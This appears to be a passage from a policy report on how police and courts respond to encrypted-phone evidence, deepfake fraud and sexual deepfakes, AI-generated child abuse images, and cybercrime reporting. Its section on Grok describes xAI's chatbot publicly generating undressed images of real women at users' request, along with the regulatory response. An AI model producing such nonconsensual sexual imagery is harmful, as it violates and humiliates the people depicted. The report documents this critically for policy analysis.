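Defence lawyers usually complain that police searched tens of thousands of phones without a reason to suspect each owner, and that nobody outside the police can check whether the messages are complete and correctly attributed. In one Italian case, prosecutors received spreadsheets with missing metadata and gaps between messages, according to Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026), an account by defence lawyers. Some users had also shared phones. If two brothers shared one, a missing message might show which of them had it when a delivery arrived, but their lawyers could not look for that message if police supplied only a selection.

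Prosecutors reply that defendants can still dispute individual messages and that other evidence often confirms them. 4ni's *Dunmurry Man Jailed For EncroChat-Linked Drugs Offences* (2026) reports that police in Northern Ireland found cannabis and more than £250,000 in cash when they searched an EncroChat user's home in 2020. The prosecutors' reply is a good one in such cases, but it doesn't help in the German ANOM cases, where the messages were regularly the only evidence.

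The German courts also pointed out that police keep some methods and sources secret in ordinary investigations. If police had to reveal every technical detail, criminals could protect themselves better. But a judge could examine the details in private, or an independent expert could test whether the data are complete, without publishing the method.

British prosecutors answered the complaint about mass searches by arguing that only criminals used EncroChat, partly on the grounds that no lawful user had complained after the hack. That is weak evidence, since a lawful user might not have wanted to attract police attention. Still, the price, the secretive sales and the content of the messages make it likely that most users were criminals. Searching users without individual suspicion is therefore less troubling than it would be on an ordinary messaging app.

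### Defendants with no court to review the hack

Mutual trust can leave a defendant without any court willing to examine the hack. In September 2024, the European Court of Human Rights rejected two British defendants' complaint against France because they hadn't first tried the French courts. But it was doubtful whether French courts would hear them, since they weren't parties to a French case.

A court in Catanzaro, in southern Italy, asked France to preserve its Sky ECC file so that Italian defendants could exercise their rights in France. France refused, saying that the file was safe and available to the parties in the case, but the Italian defendants weren't parties. On 9 October 2026 the Italian court excluded the messages and acquitted defendants of every charge that rested only on those messages, including mafia membership. The judgment isn't final.

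Other courts have excluded messages for different reasons. Computer Weekly reports that in January 2026 a court in Imperia, also in Italy, excluded all the EncroChat data because French secrecy made it impossible to check whether the data were complete or had been altered. A Spanish court acquitted 14 defendants in a cocaine case because they couldn't have their own experts examine the Sky ECC data. In Zurich, a court objected that police had taken keys from phones in Switzerland without Swiss consent. Much of what is known about these rulings comes from defence lawyers. Such rulings are few compared with the thousands of arrests and convictions.

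The EU Court of Justice will make the next major decision. France's Court of Cassation has asked it whether a person on trial in another EU country must be able to challenge the evidence-gathering in France. France, Sweden and the Czech Republic say no, while Estonia and the European Commission say yes, according to *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026) by Joint Defense Team, a group of lawyers in the case. Andrea Biondi, the Advocate General advising the court, has sided with the defendants but doesn't think the evidence should be excluded automatically, Crimesite reports.

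Biondi's solution is sensible, because a French judge has the best access to the file and a defect needn't free every defendant. But it will achieve little if French authorities still withhold the technical details. It's also unclear how much it would help Dutch defendants, since much of the Dutch evidence came through a joint investigation team, under partly different rules.

The Strasbourg court may address whether the trials were fair. In November 2025 it asked Germany to respond to a complaint by an EncroChat defendant named Silgir. The court can still reject the complaint, although Computer Weekly treats the request as proof that it is admissible. The court's questions referred to a 2023 judgment against Turkey, which had convicted a man largely for using an encrypted app and had not given him a proper chance to challenge the data.

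### From hack to judgment

The largest operations produced arrests within weeks, but the legal disputes have lasted for years.

| Network | Police began reading messages | Ruling | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | April 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice accepts the evidence, March 2022 | 23 |
| EncroChat | April 2020 | EU Court of Justice rules on transfers, April 2024 | 48 |
| EncroChat | April 2020 | Belfast court sentences a user, October 2026 | 78 |
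| ANOM | October 2019 | German Federal Constitutional Court accepts the evidence, September 2025 | 71 |
| Sky ECC | February 2021, live | Catanzaro court excludes the evidence, October 2026 | 68 |

Police searched the Belfast defendant's home in June 2020, and a court sentenced him 76 months later to four and a half years, including 27 months in custody. Many cases finished sooner, and some of the delay came from the pandemic and the work of linking usernames to people.

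## Deepfakes: fraud and sexual images of adults

Police mainly encounter deepfakes in fraud and in sexual images of people who never agreed to appear in them. Fraud was already illegal, whatever technology the fraudster used. But in 2017 few countries had a law that clearly covered fake sexual images of adults. Legislatures had to write new offences, and they disagreed about whether to punish people for making such an image, sharing it or just having it.

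### How face-swapping became easy

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped onto the performers. Samantha Cole reported on them for Motherboard that December. To make a video, the user trained a neural network on hundreds of pictures of the actress and of the performer. One part of the network learned to reduce either face to a description of its expression and angle. Two other parts, one for each person, learned to turn the description back into that person's face. The user then fed in the performer's face and had the network rebuild it as the actress's. This took a good graphics card, hours of computing and some skill.

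In January 2018, a free program called FakeApp automated most of the work of putting a person's face into a pornographic video. Reddit banned such videos the next month. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude could make a fake nude from one photo of a clothed woman, and charged $50 for pictures without a large watermark. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies were already circulating. After developers released open image models in 2022, "nudify" websites let anyone with a web browser make fake nudes, often for a dollar or two a picture.

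### What each law forbids

| Law | What it covers | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | Sharing or selling a fake nude to coerce, harass or intimidate | The person who shares it |
| California, in force 2020 | The person depicted can sue | People who make and share it, or knowingly pass it on |
| South Korea, 2020 | Making a fake in order to spread it, or spreading it | Maker and sharer |
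| South Korea, October 2024 | Making one for any purpose, and possessing, buying or watching one | Viewers too |
| England and Wales, January 2024 | Sharing one without consent | The person who shares it |
| England and Wales, February 2026 | Making one, or asking someone to | Maker and customer |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Publishing one or threatening to | The person who publishes or threatens |
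| Same Act, platform rules from May 2026 | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Websites and apps |

The early state laws were narrow. In Virginia, someone who posted a fake for fun, without meaning to harass anyone, had a defence. California's law let victims sue, but a lawsuit is little use against an anonymous poster with no money.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real intimate images as well as fakes. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors have to show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the picture isn't a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years. Someone who makes a fake and never shows it to anyone breaks the English law but not this one, though the police will rarely hear about a picture that stays on its maker's computer.

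South Korea's old law had a similar gap. According to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024), it applied only to fakes made "for the purpose of dissemination", so a suspect could say the pictures were for private use. In 2023 police made arrests in only 48% of cases, and about half of the defendants who reached court got suspended sentences.

### The first American conviction

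James Strahler, a 38-year-old from Ohio, was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He had stalked and threatened several women and sent them fake sexual pictures of themselves, some of which showed them with male relatives. In September 2026, a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

The case is a poor test of the Act. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, and those crimes probably account for most of the sentence. Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes, so the Act filled a gap. But local police had first charged him in January 2025, four months before the Act existed, and he kept harassing women after his release.

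In June 2026 the Justice Department also acted against publishers, seizing websites that showed fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

### South Korea's crackdown

In August 2024, lists circulated online in South Korea naming schools whose pupils had supposedly appeared in deepfakes. The lists were unconfirmed, but reporters and victims had found Telegram groups where members swapped fake sexual pictures of classmates, colleagues and relatives. Police began a seven-month crackdown on 28 August, and the National Assembly passed the stricter law within a month.

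Police arrested 963 people during the crackdown, compared with 267 earlier that year, according to Seol's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. That is about 138 arrests a month, up from about 33. Police detained only 59 of the 963, and 93% of those arrested were in their teens or twenties.

A second campaign, from November 2024 to October 2025, covered all sex crimes committed online. Deepfakes made up only 1,553 of the 4,413 cases reported to police, though news stories about deepfakes often cite the campaign's total of 3,557 suspects. Police solved 3,411 cases of all types, or 77%, according to The Korea Herald. If they solved deepfake cases at about the same rate, that is a big improvement on the 48% arrest rate for deepfakes in 2023.

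Arrests have since slowed. Police arrested 419 deepfake suspects in the first seven months of 2026, or about 60 a month, according to ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*, a summary of a Korean newspaper article. The crackdown may have deterred people, or police may have moved on to other things; arrest figures can't show which.

Korean police at a forum in August 2026 seemed to be struggling with deepfake sex crimes. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports that they had sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 replies (58%). A Seoul investigator, Cho Seung-no, said many young suspects saw the pictures as entertainment to share with friends and didn't realise they were committing a serious offence. Many booter customers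 had made the same mistake, so search advertisements like Britain's might be worth trying here.

### Nudify sites

Nudify sites are easier to find than their customers. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He relied mainly on California's unfair-competition law, which lets a city attorney seek fines and court orders against a business that breaks other laws. By June 2025 ten of the sites had closed or stopped serving Californians. One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

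That is a decent result for one city's lawyers, but it covers a small part of the trade, and a site that blocks Californians still works for everyone else. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites and estimated that they could be earning up to $36 million a year. Of these, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 let customers sign in with a Google account. Even if the operators are anonymous and abroad, many of their suppliers are large American companies.

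A deepfake site may have to close if it loses a supplier. Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for celebrity deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 and told visitors that a critical service provider had cut it off. Deepfake services can also be targeted through their advertising. In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company for repeatedly getting ads for its nudify apps past Meta's reviewers.

Minnesota has tried to ban nudify technology itself. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, thinks xAI has a good case because the ban is far too broad. A narrower ban is hard to draft because software that can change the clothes in a fashion photo can usually remove them as well.

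### Grok in early 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photos that other people had posted. Grok replied in public, so the pictures appeared under the women's posts. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week ending 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that over half the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some of these pictures were surely harmless, since people also ask for swimsuit pictures of themselves or imaginary characters.

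Regulators reacted much faster than they had to earlier deepfakes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in the second week of January, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later. French police searched X's Paris offices in February.

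X changed the service while most of these investigations were just starting. By mid-January it had said Grok would stop undressing real people where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). So the worst of the episode lasted about three weeks. One company ran the model and could change it for everyone, which no company can do for a model running on someone's own computer.

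The formal process has been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes possible fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and court orders that could cut X off from advertisers or block it in Britain. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom hadn't announced even a provisional decision by early December, almost eleven months after opening the case.

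The British law also has a gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can investigate X, where users share the pictures, but not the separate Grok app that produces them. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly for services where users see each other's posts, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time can fall outside it.

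### Getting the pictures removed

Victims usually care more about getting the picture removed than about sending anyone to prison, and prosecution is a poor way to get it removed. Strahler's case took 20 months from the first charges to the sentence, and a conviction doesn't delete the copies on other people's accounts.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image and identical copies within 48 hours of a request from the person depicted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the platform rules, has sent warning letters to companies, according to Inside Privacy. It also runs a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

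But victims still have to find the pictures, and a cropped version may need a new request. StopNCII, a British-run service, reduces this work. It makes a digital fingerprint of the picture on the victim's own device and shares it with participating platforms, which can then recognise copies without receiving the picture. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images.

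Takedown duties don't work on sites that ignore them, and a Korean regulator told the August forum that foreign sites rarely comply with removal requests. His agency then asks Korean internet providers to block the page, but it stays online for users elsewhere. Police action works better than takedown duties against such sites, provided the host country helps. In May 2026, Dutch authorities took down Motherless, a pornography site where Strahler had used several accounts, after CNN investigated sexual abuse material on it.

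When the picture is on a large platform, as it usually is, a takedown duty is a better way to get it removed than prosecution. Prosecutors are still needed for people like Strahler, who would post it again.

### Free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act expect platforms to delete lawful pictures too. They argue that the 48-hour deadline is too short to check whether a complaint is honest, so small sites will remove whatever anyone complains about, and large ones will leave the decision to automatic filters. The Act protects a platform from liability for removing lawful pictures in good faith, but a platform that ignores 100 valid requests risks more than $5.3 million in penalties.

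American copyright law has a similar takedown system, but it lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, and it allows lawsuits over knowingly false complaints. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does neither. Critics also worry that politicians will misuse the law. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use it for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but the FTC, which enforces the law, has become much less independent of the White House.

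Supporters reply that a removal request has to be signed, identify the picture and state a good-faith belief that it appeared without consent. Sexual pictures are also easier to recognise than defamation or a copyright breach. And wrongly removing a lawful picture is less harmful than leaving a fake up, because the platform can restore the picture but nobody can recall a fake that a woman's colleagues have all seen.

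I find the supporters more convincing on speed, since a week's delay would defeat the purpose. But they have no good answer for why posters have no right to object. Congress could let posters appeal after removal, and punish false requests, without slowing anything down.

### Why fraud needed no new offence

Fraud means deceiving someone for gain, whether with a forged letter or a cloned face, so prosecutors have been able to use ordinary law. In November 2026 an American judge sentenced a Florida man to 47 months for a $260,000 cryptocurrency fraud that used AI to copy a popular streamer's voice, according to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024) reports that Hong Kong police arrested 27 people in October 2024 over a romance fraud worth HK$360 million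 (about $46 million). The gang's members had swapped their faces for those of attractive women in video calls.

Both cases ended well for the police because the suspects were within reach. The most famous deepfake fraud hasn't.

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in London. The employee was suspicious, but joined a video call and saw what appeared to be the officer and other colleagues. After the call, the employee sent about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, and learned of the fraud only by checking with head office.

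The best account of what police found is *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, which doesn't name the firm. The whole call was a recording, probably made from public videos of the executive, so the people shown in it couldn't answer questions. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and gave the remaining instructions by text message. Police traced the money to five bank accounts in Hong Kong.

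By late 2025 investigators had released nothing new about the attackers, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*. *Arup Deepfake*, a blog post by the security company PurpleSec, says that nobody had recovered any of the money by early 2025. I wouldn't put much weight on that source alone, but no report of a recovery contradicts it.

In deepfake fraud, speed matters more than forensics. In April 2023 a man in northern China sent 4.3 million yuan to someone who had used his friend's face in a video call. He phoned the friend soon afterwards, and police and the bank saved most of the money. In the United States, the FBI tried to freeze transfers in 3,900 fraud cases of all kinds in 2025 and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58% (FBI, 2026). Those were cases where somebody raised the alarm in time to try, and the frozen money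 was only about 3% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing that year.

Police can also arrest the people who lend fraudsters their bank accounts. Hong Kong police arrested 71 of them in January 2026, according to Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts*. The largest case was a HK$134 million transfer to someone posing as a company's chief executive. Ma mentions no deepfakes, and the fraudsters who targeted Arup may not have needed one either.

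### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to give separate figures for AI. It counted 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million. Scams that imitate a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice, cost victims just over $5 million.

The category includes scripts and emails written by chatbots, so none of these is a count of deepfakes. It also depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise AI was involved, so the figure is probably too low. Parts of it could be too high if they include people who lost money to fake "AI trading" schemes whose operators used no AI.

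Hong Kong's figures show how limited such counts are. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) records 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026 and no deepfake scams, which is hard to believe. The Hong Kong government doesn't keep separate figures on the use of AI in blackmail because it regards AI as one means of committing the crime, not as a separate category. That is sound law, but it means the police can't tell whether the problem is growing.

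### How long the response took

The lags for sexual images start in December 2017, when Cole reported on the Reddit videos, and those for fraud start in March 2019, when criminals apparently used a cloned voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company.

| Lag to | Sexual images of adults | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| First major police action | 34 months (two arrests in Tokyo, October 2020) | 53 months (nine arrests in Hong Kong, August 2023) |
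| First law written for the problem | 15 months (Virginia, March 2019) | 76 months (Pennsylvania, July 2025) |
| First measured reduction in harm | none established | none established |

The Tokyo police had to use defamation and copyright law. If only a nationwide campaign counts as a major police response, the police lag for sexual images is 80 months, ending with South Korea's crackdown. The federal law in the United States took 89 months.

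The starting date for fraud is uncertain because the 2019 case rests on an insurer's account and nobody has published the recording. If we counted from the Arup case instead, the police lag would be negative, because Hong Kong police had broken up a gang that used face-swapping to apply for loans five months before that case. Fraud was already a crime, but Pennsylvania's law made using a deepfake to defraud someone a separate offense.

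Fraud losses in Hong Kong fell by 11% in 2025, to about HK$8.1 billion, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. Too few cases were labelled as deepfakes to tell whether deepfake fraud fell too.

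## Child abuse images made with open image models

The first sizeable record of police and courts dealing with the misuse of open-weight models concerns child sexual abuse images. Specialist police units already existed and large platforms were already searching for such images, advantages the authorities may not have against other kinds of misuse.

### What changed in 2022

Until 2022 the best image generators ran on their developers' servers, where the developers could refuse requests or close accounts. In August of that year the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a capable model that anyone could download and run on a good home computer. The company could publish rules for its use, but it couldn't see what people made or take the model back.

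The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, first saw AI-generated ones in spring 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). That was about eight months after the release.

### What the counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation's first report on AI-generated child abuse images, in October 2023, covered a single dark-web forum. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month, and analysts judged 2,978 of those they examined to be illegal in Britain. The charity's later figures cover a full year of its work across the internet, so they can't be compared with those in the first report.

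| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

The 14% comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the 2024 total in the first row is calculated from it. The last row, from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), counts reports, and a single report can lead to one picture or hundreds. The Japan Times (2025) gave figures in another unit, webpages, which rose 400% in the first half of 2025, from 42 to 210.

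Without the videos, the first row falls by about a third, from about 7,000 still images in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The number then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2025 fall may have occurred because offenders switched to video for a time, or because analysts recognised fewer of the pictures as synthetic. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) explains that analysts label an item as AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes, and such mistakes become rarer as models improve.

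Reports from children are rising too. A British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves removed received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

The American figures instead count reports to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). American online companies must report any apparent abuse material they find to the CyberTipline. NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing police could act on. Amazon had reportedly found the material while screening AI training data. Another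 version of NCMEC's *Generative AI* page gives the 2025 total as more than 400,000, apparently excluding Amazon's reports.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and about 30,000 more concerned attempts to generate them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can report what users ask for, but it can't see what people generate with a model on a home computer. NCMEC learns of those images only if someone sends or posts them, so its figures can't show how many people make them.

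### How police found the suspects

In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had apparently sent AI-generated abuse images to a child. The user had told the child that he made the images with Stable Diffusion, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026). Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices. The Independent reports that they found more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them showing child abuse. Newser's *Appeal asks is sex abuse material of fake kids legal* describes the case as potentially the first federal charge over abuse images made entirely with AI.

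The best-known early British sentence was Hugh Nelson's. Greater Manchester Police arrested him in June 2023 after he dealt with an undercover officer in a chatroom, according to The Independent's *Paedophile who made ‘chilling’ AI child abuse images jailed in landmark case*. He had sold images based on photographs of real children. Police identified some of those children from his devices and found others at risk through his online contacts, according to Business Manchester's *Man who made AI child abuse images jailed for 18 years* (2024).

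Hugh Nelson's 18-year sentence isn't a good guide to how courts will punish image-making alone, because he had also encouraged men to rape children (Crown Prosecution Service, *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*). The case may not be evidence about open-weight models either, since IWF's *Paedophile Hugh Nelson who made AI child abuse images from real pictures* (2024) reports that he used a 3D character generator.

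In February 2024, magistrates in Poole, England, banned a convicted sex offender from using AI image generators for five years without police permission. The order named Stable Diffusion. Police can enforce it only by inspecting his devices.

Operation Cumberland, led by Danish police, was much larger. The International's *AI-Generated Child Abuse Images* reports that the main suspect, a Dane arrested in November 2024, sold access to AI-generated images through his own website, where users made a token payment and received a password. Police then identified 273 suspects, searched 33 homes and arrested 25 people, most of them on 26 February 2025. Police in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for instance, used information from Europol to find a suspect, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*. Europol didn't explain in its announcement how Danish police first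 found the website's owner or which software he used.

Where the first lead is known, it came from the offender sending or selling images, and seized devices then supplied most of the evidence. No lead came from the model itself in any of these cases. This is encouraging in one way, because offenders who share images can be caught however they made them. But the record covers only cases police know about, so it would leave out a person who makes images and never shows them to anyone, just as conviction rates leave out investigations defeated by encryption.

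### Private possession under the US Constitution

American law on synthetic images is much older than image models. In 1996 Congress banned computer-generated pictures that appeared to show children in sexual acts. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered pictures that were neither obscene nor made by abusing a child. Congress replaced it in 2003 with a narrower law that covers only obscene images but applies even if the child doesn't exist. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under this law with producing, distributing and possessing such images, and with sending them to a minor.

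In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge against Anderegg. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the government can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The Court made an exception in 1990 for images of real children, because each copy harms the child again and buyers encourage more abuse. Prosecutors conceded that Anderegg's images didn't show a real child.

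The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. According to the opinion, reproduced in full in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors argued that offenders use synthetic images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real ones, and that the two are becoming too hard to tell apart. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002. That ruling had left room for stronger evidence of a link between synthetic images and abuse, but prosecutors hadn't supplied any.

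The government also argued that the case involved interstate commerce because Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges were not persuaded, since the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, and the other three charges against Anderegg, including production, remain. Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* describes a 2025 case in which another appeals court rejected a challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene cartoon images of children. The Supreme Court's 2002 decision left in place a separate ban on altered pictures of real children. So the ruling mainly protects people who keep wholly synthetic images at home, whom police would rarely find unless they did something else.

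Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, agrees that the Court needs to clarify the law. The two judges also raised an argument that prosecutors hadn't made, that if developers train models on images of real abuse, demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones. This would bring the case closer to the 1990 exception, but someone would have to show that training creates such demand. The abuse images known to have been in one large training dataset were there because a program had collected links from the web, which isn't much evidence that anyone was buying such images.

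### Britain's offence aimed at the tools

British prosecutors had fewer problems with synthetic images. Since 1994 the law has treated a realistic fake photograph of child abuse, or "pseudo-photograph", much like a real one, and possessing one at home is a crime. Many other countries had no such law in 2025, which Europol said made Operation Cumberland "exceptionally challenging", according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*.

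British law lacked an offence covering the software. The government announced one in February 2025, and Parliament passed it in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or altered to produce child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). Companies as well as individuals can commit the offence, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026).

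It is unclear whether the offence is in force. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) said the Act would take effect on 29 June, but in late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked this section as "prospective", meaning it had not yet started. Different parts of a British Act often start on different dates, and the official website can be slow to record them.

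The offence does not cover general-purpose models, even if an offender could misuse one. This avoids criminalising millions of ordinary users, but prosecutors must show that someone built or adapted a model to make abuse images. That should be easy to prove if the model was altered only for that purpose, and harder if it was altered to produce adult pornography but can also produce abuse images. The offence doesn't help police decide whose computer to seize. It should be most useful when they have seized one and found the model but no images.

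The Act also addresses the risk that developers and safety researchers could break the law by checking whether a model can produce illegal images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers can now authorise organisations to possess these generators for testing. Another new offence covers certain online activities, such as running a forum, when they are done to facilitate child abuse, and could apply to someone running a website like the one in Operation Cumberland.

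### Removing models and datasets

Developers and hosting sites could act without waiting for a law, but they usually did so only after many people had copied the material. In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version of Stable Diffusion, having filtered sexual images out of the training data. Many users complained and kept using the first version.

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand confirmed abuse images through links in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, took it offline and released a new version in August 2024 without 2,236 suspect links. That same month Runway, a company that had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 of the model from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, but other users' copies stayed there.

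Civitai, a popular site for customised image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Within about two months, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Most imitated famous women, so this was mainly a problem of adult deepfakes, but if a site removed models made for child abuse images, users would probably copy those elsewhere too.

Removing a model from a hosting site still makes it harder for new users to find, as domain seizures did with booters. But people who have already downloaded the model don't need the site again, so removal affects them much less.

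### Telling real children from synthetic ones

When police find an unfamiliar abuse image, their most urgent task is to identify the child and find out whether the abuse is continuing. They may spend days searching for a child who doesn't exist, or wrongly decide that a picture is synthetic and leave a real child with an abuser. Riehle (2025), in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describes this as a major difficulty for investigators.

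Some AI-generated images depict real children. Offenders alter photographs of children they know and make new images of children whose abuse is already on record. The IWF says its analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. A large set of images can show a single child, so the IWF warns in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* against reading the report's figures as a number of children.

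Automatic detection of synthetic images is of limited help when most seized images are real. Suppose 200 of 10,000 seized images are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. It would flag 180 synthetic images and 490 real ones. If police set aside everything it flagged, most of the images they ignored would show real children. The detector could help them decide what to examine first, but they would still have to look at the rest.

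Uncertainty about whether an image is real also helps defendants. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that a genuine recording of abuse came from an AI model. Offenders can also edit real pictures to make them look computer-generated. This matters more in the United States, where a possession charge may depend on proving that the child is real, than in Britain, where a realistic fake is illegal too. In 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the government might be allowed to restrict synthetic images if they ever made it impossible to prosecute people for real ones. The two judges in Anderegg's case noted that, according to some experts, synthetic images may now have that effect. But nobody has published a count of prosecutions that failed for this reason, and the Supreme Court would probably want one before allowing such a restriction.

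### How long the response took

The lags run from the IWF's first sightings in spring 2023, counted as April.

| Lag to | Months | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First major police action | 13 | Anderegg's arrest, May 2024 |
| First law written for the problem | 36 | Britain's offence on image generators, April 2026 |
| First measured reduction in harm | none | No lasting reduction |

Nelson was arrested after only two months, but his case apparently didn't involve an open-weight model. If only an international operation counts as a major action, the police lag is 22 months, ending with the Cumberland arrests.

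The second lag would be much shorter if it were measured to a law on the images instead of the tools. Louisiana made deepfakes of children a specific crime in June 2023, and California extended its law to AI-generated abuse images in September 2024. Older British and American laws already covered many of these images before anyone could download Stable Diffusion. The courts have been slower than the police. Almost three years after Meta's report, Anderegg's case had produced an important constitutional ruling but no trial.

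## Police and court capacity: reporting, staffing and evidence from abroad

Police units that investigate child abuse images get a steady supply of reports from online platforms. Investigations of hacking or online fraud usually start with a report from the victim, but most victims never make one.

### From victim to charge in England and Wales

England and Wales publish unusually full figures on what happens to these crimes. Each year interviewers ask a large sample of people which crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. Victims of fraud or computer misuse (hacking and malware) can report it to a national centre, Report Fraud, which was called Action Fraud until December 2025. Its staff send police forces the cases that have a usable lead.

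| Year to March 2025 | Computer misuse | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents estimated from the survey | 692,000 | 4.2 million |
| Reports to Action Fraud | 55,576 | 299,046 |
| Offences referred to a police force | 2,202 | 50,715 |
| Offences that led to a charge or summons | 61 | 5,530 |
| Convictions | no matching figure | no matching figure |

The survey estimates come from the Office for National Statistics and the other figures from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025). Together they give roughly one charge for every 11,000 incidents of computer misuse and one for every 760 frauds. These ratios are rough because the survey leaves out crimes against businesses, many charges concern crimes from earlier years, and one offender may have hundreds of victims.

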